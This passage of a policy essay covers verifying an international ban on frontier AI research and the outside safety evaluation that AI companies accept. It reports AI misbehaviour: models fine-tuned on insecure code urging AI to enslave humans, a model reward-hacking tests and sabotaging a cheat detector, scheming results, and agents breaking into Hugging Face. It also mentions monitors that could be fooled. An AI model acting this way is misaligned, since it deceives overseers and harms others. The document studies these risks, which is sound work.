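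Most work on hidden research therefore assumes an international agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft of one. It was written by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the size at which the American state laws begin to apply. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility, and some AI research would be illegal at any scale.

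They concede that governments do not yet have the political will for this. In 2025 they estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the rule elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. One country's rule can therefore delay dangerous research that moves abroad, but probably not for long.

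### Watching, tracking and searching

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcement of such an agreement into three tasks. Inspectors have to watch the facilities that companies and governments declare, track new chips from the factory to those facilities, and find undeclared chips.

Inspectors at a declared facility could use tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun samples of the declared work to see whether the results match. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, they could have the power cut. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work even for small facilities, though at a higher cost, because inspectors would monitor each chip separately. Baker, Kulp and colleagues are more cautious in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They describe sensors and chip features that could check a company's work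 without exposing its secrets, but engineers have yet to build or properly test many of them.

New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. As a last resort, governments could stop production. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to hunting for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, none of which has to be large.

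Tracking new chips does nothing about the millions that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for those chips to fail first. They define the *enforcement breaking point* as the amount of compute at which a method of enforcement stops working. Satellite surveillance, for example, works against a project that needs a huge data centre but not against one that needs a single room. A smaller site looks more like an ordinary building, and there are more ordinary buildings of that size to confuse it with.

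| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | What it could be confused with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on so small a building | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, plus smelters, factories and cryptocurrency mines |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those of hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres, plus many other large buildings |
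| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, plus millions of mid-sized businesses |

Satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. This figure comes from one study, where an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. But a site well below 10 megawatts could still break the draft agreement. Scher and colleagues calculate that 10,000 H100s would pass 10^24 operations in little more than a day, and that 100 H100s, which fit in a shipping container, would do so in about four months.

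### The chips nobody can place

The research organisation Epoch AI has tried to locate the world's largest AI data centres from public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The other 85% are not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI looked only for large sites. It also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million, and the rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

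Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, but it isn't reassuring, because 100,000 chips would be enough for a very large training run. Some chips have certainly gone missing from the official trade. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

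Finding a data centre may not reveal whose project it runs. *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, a 404 Media article, cites Epoch AI as saying that developers rent computing from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and that the arrangement for a particular site is sometimes secret. A forbidden project could therefore rent computing in a known data centre.

An owner who wants to hide a site can also put it underground or inside a factory that already uses a lot of electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) found that power and cooling for 100,000 H100s under the sea would be manageable, but repairs would not. Meta's cluster of 16,384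 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3. At the same failure rate per chip, 100,000 H100s would have about 47 a day, and technicians cannot easily open a sealed capsule on the seabed to replug a cable.

An underwater site would also need a heavy power cable. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay one, and they normally broadcast their positions. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheat would more likely choose an underground or disguised site. The team had only three people, who worked from public documents and advice from other researchers. An inspectorate with limited staff could use studies like theirs to decide which kinds of site to leave until later.

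### Why research is harder to find than training

The point at which detection fails matters more each year because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about three a year. At that rate, a project that needs 100,000 H100s today would need 10,000 in about two years and 1,000 in about four. Satellites that could find it today would soon be unable to. This is the main reason Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as training.

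But the research itself needs far less compute than a frontier training run. Barnett listed 36 innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used in *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He worked out from the original papers how much hardware each innovation required. A limit of 8 H100s would have ruled out only about half of them. The researchers who invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, used one machine less than a tenth as fast as a single H100.

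Eight H100s cost about $250,000 in 2025 and draw about as much power as a home charger for an electric car. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites Barnett's result and says he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Even the draft agreement would leave such clusters unmonitored, because its limit is 16 H100s. An inspector who did find one would still have to work out whether its owner was studying a better training method or, say, protein structures.

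Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, earlier work that an innovation built on, and anything the companies never published, so the research took more computing power than they show. But researchers who had to work under a limit would probably waste less. The amount of hardware used to develop new innovations has been growing by a factor of about 2.1 a year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s, which are easier to notice than eight but still too few for satellites to find reliably.

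Three other facts help the inspectors. First, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a hidden team eventually has to test its ideas on more chips. Second, few people can do this research. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, and the people critical to frontier development probably number in the hundreds. Third, most people obey the law. Scher guesses that if governments made frontier research a crime, the effort devoted to it would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, because investors would leave and researchers would not risk prison. He calls this figure speculative.

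The shortage of skilled people may not last. AI systems already do part of the research at the leading companies, and a hidden project could run as many copies of such a system as its chips allowed. It would then need fewer experts, so inspectors would have fewer people to question. The need for large tests is a more lasting obstacle, because an automated researcher also has to find out whether its ideas work at scale.

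### Five methods from Scher's catalogue

Scher lists 28 ways to check whether people are obeying a ban on research, or to make the ban harder to break. They range from search warrants to monitoring chip factories. Five of the most promising are rewards for whistleblowers, resident inspectors, code review, interviews and challenge inspections.

Whistleblowers are probably the best hope of finding an undeclared project. Scher would model rewards for them on a programme run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the money it collects as a result. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar share of the $1 million maximum fine under California's SB 53 would be at most $300,000, which may not tempt a well-paid AI researcher to risk a career. To offer more, a government would have to pay from a separate fund or raise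 the fines. Someone who reports on their own state needs asylum more than money, and the draft agreement would offer it to whistleblowers and their families.

The chance that someone reports a hidden project depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose each of them has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 300 people, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. With 30 people, it is about 26%. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 529 to Llama 3, and those lists probably omit the builders, suppliers and accountants who would also notice something. A project of that size would be hard to keep secret in an open society, though a government could try to prevent reports by choosing loyal people, telling each of them little and watching them closely.

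Baker and colleagues suggest a way for employees to talk to foreign inspectors despite surveillance by their employer. Each relevant employee would regularly visit an office the inspectors control, and all visits would last equally long, so the employer could not tell who had talked. The inspectors would also show employees the parts of the company's declarations about their own work. An engineer who has never heard of a secret project may still notice that a declared project used far fewer chips than the company claims.

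Resident inspectors work full-time at a declared site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept them at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. They can learn what a normal day looks like, which an auditor on a yearly visit cannot, and they can ask about a change on the day it happens. But they see only their assigned site, and a government would have to pay enough to attract people who could otherwise work for AI companies.

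No resident inspector could read all the code that a frontier developer writes, so Scher proposes that an AI system do it. The system would scan the company's programs and experiment logs and report only signs of forbidden research, which would protect trade secrets. The inspectors would need proof that the company had submitted all its code, and that nobody had tricked the system or trained it to ignore violations. They would also need a definition of forbidden research precise enough for a program to apply. Scher leaves that definition to others.

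Monitoring large clusters could also expose hidden research. A secret team that discovers a better training method on eight chips will want to use it on a large cluster, and nearly all large clusters would be monitored under an agreement. Inspectors there would compare the code for each training run with the methods known when the ban began. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had continued the research after the ban. This check would not catch a team that also had a large hidden cluster.

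Interviews could expose hidden research because it is hard to get many people to tell the same lie. The treaty that bans chemical weapons already lets inspectors question staff at a facility. For AI, inspectors could ask researchers separately what they had worked on since the ban and compare their answers with one another and with the company's records. Lie detectors would add little, since scientists have not shown that they are reliable for screening. The public record can help inspectors decide whom to interview. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it. A small group could look for AI researchers who have stopped publishing, although many now stop simply because they have joined a company.

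A challenge inspection is a visit at short notice to a site that another country suspects. The chemical weapons treaty lets any member demand one anywhere in another member's territory, and the other member cannot refuse, but no country has ever used this right. The draft agreement would require access within 24 hours and allow up to 20 such inspections a year in each country. A council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and because its only members at first would be the United States and China, either could block an inspection of itself. A day is too short to empty a large data centre, but someone could remove eight chips from an office in that time unless officials were already searching everyone who left.

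A small group can help a government choose which site to inspect. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group announced that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities, including one near the town of Natanz. That December the Institute for Science and International Security, a small think tank in Washington, published commercial satellite images of Natanz and identified it as a probable uranium enrichment plant. International inspectors visited in February 2003 and confirmed this. Intelligence agencies may well have known already, and some observers suspect that one tipped off the opposition group. Even so, publication made it much harder for Iran to delay the inspectors.

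| Method | What governments must supply | What a small group could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower rewards | A reward fund, protection from retaliation, asylum | Legal advice, secure contact, a draft statute |
| Resident inspectors | A right of entry, competitive salaries | Training material, lists of warning signs from past incidents |
| Code review | Access to all the code, a definition of forbidden research | A free reviewing program, tests with violations planted in ordinary code |
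| Interviews | The power to summon researchers, safeguards against abuse | Analysis of who has stopped publishing |
| Challenge inspections | A treaty right that the inspected country cannot veto | Evidence about a particular site |

Testing code review is perhaps the best fit for a few people with technical skills. They could hide fifty forbidden methods in ordinary research code, run several reviewing programs on it, and publish how many violations and false alarms each one reported. They wouldn't need any government's permission. Like other work on verification, this could also help evaders, who would learn what the programs miss. Scher warns that governments could use some of the 28 methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. This risk is low for whistleblower programmes and high for software that records everything researchers do on their computers.

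### A ban without inspectors

The clearest historical test of an unverified ban on research is the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It prohibits countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of violating it can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

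The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which officially made vaccines and other medical products but secretly developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. Former officials and historians estimate that the whole programme, including its military laboratories, employed up to about 60,000 people at its peak. The programme continued for about 17 years after the convention took effect.

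Western governments had suspicions but little proof. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly questioned this in 1980, but some independent scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the Soviet explanation plausible. Meselson could not investigate in Sverdlovsk until 1992. His team mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak and found that most of them had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

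By then insiders had revealed the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the work in detail. Britain and the United States privately confronted the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev the next year, and in January 1991 their experts visited four sites, where their hosts obstructed them. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed that the programme was even larger than Pasechnik knew. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation the same year.

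This history counts against relying on whistleblowers alone. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme for many years, yet the West did not hear from a senior insider until 1989. If each of 30,000 people had had a one-in-10,000 chance of exposing it in a given year, someone would very probably have done so within the first year. Secrecy, travel restrictions and fear of punishment evidently made the real chance far lower. Many staff also knew only their own part of the work and may have believed it was defensive.

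An American AI company would find such secrecy much harder to maintain, because its employees can change jobs, travel and talk to journalists. A state project in a closed country could be almost as secret as the Soviet programme and would leave fewer physical traces. Biopreparat needed fermentation tanks, and the programme tested weapons on an island in the Aral Sea, while a team working on AI algorithms might need only a room of chips.

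The convention did not stop the Soviet programme, and there is little evidence that it slowed it. It may have made the danger worse by giving cautious governments a reason to relax. But once Pasechnik had talked, Britain and the United States could call the programme a violation, which they could not have done without the convention. This history is strong evidence against a ban without inspections, but much weaker evidence against one with resident inspectors and challenge inspections, since the convention had neither.

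### What a leaky ban could still achieve

Critics of imperfect bans have a strong argument when the danger is superintelligence. If one hidden success would be enough for a catastrophe, a ban that catches nine projects out of ten might not prevent it. Honest developers would stop first, leaving the research to people who care less about rules and perhaps less about safety.

But a hidden project would progress more slowly than the industry it replaced. Suppose that a ban cut research effort to 10% of its earlier level, the top of Scher's range, and that progress slowed in proportion. The compute needed for a given ability would then fall by about 10% a year instead of by two-thirds. A project that now needs 100,000 H100s would need only 10,000 after about 21 years, rather than two. Progress would probably slow by less than the cut in effort, because a smaller field would drop its least promising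 ideas first. If progress varied with the square root of effort, the same fall would take nearly seven years. Automated researchers could shorten either delay. A ban that many people broke could still provide several years for safety research or for improving detection.

Violators also have to stay small to stay hidden. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) describes a similar pattern in which some states that want nuclear weapons respond to strong detection by building up legal civilian technology and putting off the decision to make a bomb. Inspectors can rarely see the final assembly of a weapon, so they concentrate on the uranium and plutonium it needs. Chips play much the same part in the proposed AI agreements. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because a state that stops just short of a bomb can finish one quickly, and a country with thousands of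 declared chips could likewise start prohibited research quickly if it left an AI agreement.

The value of a leaky ban therefore depends on how much compute a dangerous system would need. If it needs 100,000 chips, chip tracking, satellites and whistleblowers would together probably expose or deter most projects. If a new method makes a hundred chips enough, the critics are right that a disciplined state could hide any project it wanted to. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, but the first is more likely to hold soon than in ten years, which favours early enforcement.

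Imperfect detection can also produce false accusations. A smelter and a disguised data centre can have similar electricity bills, so a government could easily mistake one for the other. The draft agreement would allow its members to sabotage or bomb a data centre, as a last resort, if they had credible evidence that someone there was trying to build superintelligence. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over stockpiles of chemical and biological weapons that turned out not to exist. If an independent group published its own analysis of a suspected site, including its doubts, other governments could check it before anyone acted.

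## What companies accept without being forced

AI companies already use outsiders' research, publish safety frameworks that outsiders first proposed, and let a few outsiders inspect their work, though no law made them start. The third premise of the pessimistic argument, that a small group can only ask governments to monitor the industry, is therefore false as it stands. But a company can stop doing what it agreed to voluntarily, so the value of each practice depends on why the company agreed to it.

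### From an odd result to a training method

In February 2025 Betley, Tan and colleagues, led by Owain Evans of the small Californian non-profit Truthful AI, reported an accidental discovery in *Emergent Misalignment*. They had fine-tuned GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant provides insecure code without saying so. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions chosen to reveal the effect, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, and some called for AI to enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

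In one control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant's answers contained the same code, but the model trained on them gave almost no misaligned answers. The harm evidently came from what the bad code implied about the assistant's intentions, a finding that proved useful.

OpenAI's researchers reproduced the effect within four months and reported that a few hundred good examples could reverse it. In November 2025 Anthropic found that something similar could happen in its own training. Models learn to program partly by *reinforcement learning*, trial and error in which they earn a reward when their code passes a test. Some learn to cheat, for instance by making the program exit before the test can fail. Anthropic let an experimental model learn such cheats in real training exercises, and the model became deceptive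 in other ways. When asked to help build a tool for detecting cheats, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time.

The remedy resembles the control experiment with the security class. *Inoculation prompting* adds a line to the training instructions saying that cheating is acceptable in this exercise. The model may still cheat, but cheating no longer breaks its instructions, so it doesn't learn to be deceptive in general. In Anthropic's experiment, this cut the wider misalignment by 75–90%, although the model still cheated almost every time. Tan and other outsiders had published one of the first two papers on the method a month earlier. Anthropic said it was already using the method to train Claude.

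Anthropic had good commercial reasons to do so. Customers don't want a programming assistant that deceives them, and the remedy takes only one sentence. But Anthropic never promised to continue. If the method ever made Claude worse at programming, Anthropic could drop it, and outsiders might not find out. The discovery's effect on the risk is also hard to judge, because Anthropic might have noticed the problem in its own models anyway, though probably later.

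### Tests that companies borrow

Companies also adopt outsiders' ways of measuring danger. In March 2025 METR proposed describing a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can finish. It collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, timed skilled people on most of them, and ran models on the same tasks. For each model it then fitted a curve, which in simplified notation is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

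where p is the chance that the model finishes a task that takes a person time t, and β measures how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The *time horizon*, h, is the length of task that the model finishes half the time. If β is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and 20% of tasks four times as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then Anthropic's newest model, had a horizon of about an hour, and the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

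OpenAI lists METR's time horizon among the outside assessments of GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and thought the model unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Nothing suggests that this result changed a decision. By February 2026 the measure had also become imprecise. METR estimated a horizon of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a plausible range of 6 to 98 hours. The range was so wide because the model could already do nearly all the tasks.

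The Virology Capabilities Test, made by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, has spread further. Epoch AI found that it was one of the three public tests that companies used most often to check whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. It asks a model to work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure, and SecureBio tried to write questions whose answers nobody could find online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. A company that wanted to build such a test would have to recruit dozens of virologists, so it has good reason to use a ready-made one. The company still decides what to do if its model scores highly.

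Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, first published its own results and later began testing for OpenAI. In December 2024 it reported that several of six frontier models could *scheme*, or covertly pursue a goal, when researchers strongly pushed them towards it. According to its *Scheming research*, Apollo has since tested OpenAI's models for their safety reports, including GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026. Two days later, OpenAI agents, including copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, broke into Hugging Face. Apollo had looked for deception, scheming and sabotage, but the attack involved hundreds of agents in a badly sealed test, and those conditions are hard to reproduce in an assessment before release.

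Some safety researchers propose that outsiders comment on the documents in which companies set out how their models should behave, which would take even fewer resources. OpenAI's version, the Model Spec, covers matters such as conflicting instructions from a user and a developer. An outsider can look for gaps and contradictions in it and suggest better wording. In 2025 OpenAI compared the Model Spec with the views of about a thousand people around the world and changed some passages. Better wording reduces the risk only if training makes the model follow it, which an outsider can test on the public model.

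### A standard that companies could rewrite

Safety frameworks, which three American states now require, began as a proposal from a small group called ARC Evals, the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center, a Californian non-profit. In 2023 the team developed what it called responsible scaling policies, under which a developer commits in advance to stop building more capable models if its safeguards aren't good enough for the dangerous abilities it finds. Late that year the team became an independent organisation, METR.

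Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, after consulting ARC Evals. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own frameworks. Twelve companies had done so by the end of 2025, and METR updated its comparison of their frameworks that December.

Companies gave up little by adopting a framework in 2023, because no model was close to the dangerous abilities it described. Publishing one also impressed officials and recruits, and made companies without one look careless. By May 2025, this proposal from outside had changed how a company released a product. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would substantially help someone make a biological weapon, so it released the model with stricter safeguards, as its framework required.

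The promise to stop was a much bigger concession, but Anthropic's 2024 revision still contained it. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the company as making its policy "more flexible" while keeping its commitment not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, doubted that such promises would hold. He told Mint in *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* that companies without hard constraints could easily persuade themselves to cut safety work short to keep up with competitors.

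OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025. It stopped tracking persuasion as a severe danger and reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The next month Anthropic narrowed its security standard, which no longer had to protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from employees who already had access to the systems that handle them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training if its safeguards fell short, even if other developers continued. It argued that stopping alone would leave the lead to less careful developers. It instead promised regular risk reports and nonbinding public safety goals.

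Anthropic's argument is partly persuasive, since its competitors would probably have carried on. But the company made the promise when keeping it required no sacrifice, and withdrew it as its models came closer to the dangerous abilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI safety practices often depart from established risk management, in which an organisation decides how much risk is acceptable before it measures the risk. A company that revises its limits as its models approach them reverses that order. The state laws allow such revisions.

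The risk reports give outsiders something to check. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report on the danger of AI systems automating AI research. It then published a second review, based on changes it expected Anthropic to make, and listed how the two reviews differed. Readers can therefore see where outside criticism probably changed Anthropic's account of its own risks.

### Assessors inside the companies

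Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that outside evaluators often get limited access to a model, limited information and little time, and that the EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI went further in February 2026, when they began giving METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states whether the companies' redactions removed anything important to its conclusions.

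After the attack on Hugging Face, two companies promised to go further. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, and Sam Altman promised that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two American research groups, Transluce and Goodfire.

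| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and most details of model architecture | Its own findings, with redactions only in narrow categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Agreed models, data and periods, and staff approved by OpenAI | Two reports, with redactions of confidential material |
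| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | A few models, at least one of them internal, and selected tests and records | Findings about released models only, with redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Intermediate versions of the model and records of its training and monitoring | Its findings, with redactions of confidential material |
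| Goodfire at OpenAI | How models work internally during training | Internal models and systems | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR has much more freedom at Anthropic than the assessors have at OpenAI. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company laptops and office space, that Anthropic cannot veto their findings, and that they can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic can also share details of a model's architecture when a question requires them. In return, the six may not share their work with other METR staff, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

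Anthropic gives evaluators one of three tiers of access, and only METR is in the top one. SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators study a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors are short and narrow. Six people from Apollo Research will work there for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project and acknowledges that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for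 more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit, because the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion was an internal model. Transluce will at least give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is reasonable for a security hole that criminals could use, but harder to justify for a finding that a model about to go on sale is dangerous. No law obliges either company to keep its assessors, so each can presumably end the arrangement early, and OpenAI's pilots will lapse unless it renews them.

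Interviews are another weak point. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, although it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. If an employee outside the approved group approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the Nightingale group that investigated the German wiki, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. Some staff knew about the agents' first message board by late May, so an assessor with access to those messages might have first heard of it there.

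Critics concluded that Altman had not kept his promise. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, one of whom, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack. All three said OpenAI was backing away from employee-level access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (thezvi) pointed out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, though he was glad they were happening at all. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

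Invited testing has changed how OpenAI monitors its models. In 2026, METR found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement-learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). OpenAI may have planned some of this after the summer's incidents, but the test gave its security staff a list of specific faults and a reason to fix them before METR published.

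### The White House Accord

Political pressure also pushed companies towards outside assessment. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists them as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which SpaceX owns. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says they pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presented its four agreements partly as a way of keeping that pledge, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

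On 3 December the White House told the companies to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Some auditors may therefore start before anyone has agreed what they should check against. The Accord is voluntary and sets no fine for a company that breaks it, but a state attorney general could cite a broken public promise as evidence that the company misled its customers.

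### Dependence on goodwill

Evaluators have a reason to be lenient if a company can refuse to invite them back. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that some experts fear evaluators will be at the companies' mercy, because the companies choose them and no law sets the terms. The negotiations gave this fear some support. In September, Amodei said evaluators should publish their key findings without editorial control. But Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications as late as 5 October, according to people familiar with the talks. By 8 October, Anthropic had softened its position with some evaluators.

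Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. It reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports and redacted only confidential information. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) still objected that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors can investigate. The article discloses that the magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI.

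Money can create the same dependence. METR takes no money from AI companies, and Transluce is accepting none for its pilot, except that OpenAI is covering the computing costs. But Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting firm that earns money by helping businesses use AI, to evaluate Claude. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, more than a hundred times METR's budget for 2025.

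The best reply to the objection is that an assessor can make a company's interference visible. Apollo, Transluce and METR may all explain publicly how limits on their work affected their conclusions. A company that removes an assessor the week before a report invites suspicion that the report was bad. It will tolerate the assessor as long as it expects that suspicion to hurt more than the findings. This works fairly well for moderately embarrassing results but badly for the most important ones, those that would stop a valuable model from going on sale.

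These public explanations already seem to help readers judge how much to trust a safety report. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI's limits on access might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion, according to Nightingale researchers. Readers therefore know that a report without alarming findings would be weak evidence of safety, although they won't necessarily know what Apollo missed.

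A law could make goodwill less important without forcing anyone to take part. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments license private bodies to certify AI developers. A developer that chose to join would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. It would lose that protection if it left, so it would have a lasting reason to accept inspection. But no customer was involved in the Hugging Face attack, and a company whose main danger comes from its internal research would gain less from this protection.

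### Who should do which work

One AI safety researcher argued in mid-2026 that insiders should concentrate on reducing the risk directly and outsiders on changing the companies' incentives. The researcher guesses that insiders are 3 to 100 times more productive at making a reasonably careful company's models safer. Insiders know which methods the company uses, have unpublished data, more compute and better models, and can install what they build. On that estimate, ten outsiders would achieve as much as about three insiders at best, and a tenth as much as one insider at worst.

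Outsiders are better placed than insiders to make companies face consequences for carelessness. Officials may doubt that an insider is neutral, and she risks her job and her shares by speaking out. When OpenAI fired three researchers, it said they had shared information improperly in a collaboration with outsiders. Whether or not that was fair, their former colleagues now have reason to be more careful. An outsider can publish an unflattering test, brief a legislator or advise on a lawsuit without asking the company.

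The range of 3 to 100 is a guess without data behind it, and the true figure probably varies a lot by task. For example, compute helps little with noticing that a model trained on bad code has started praising tyrants. If five companies adopt an outsider's method, it may reduce the risk more than the work of an insider who is three times as productive but helps only one company. However, companies often don't adopt outsiders' methods.

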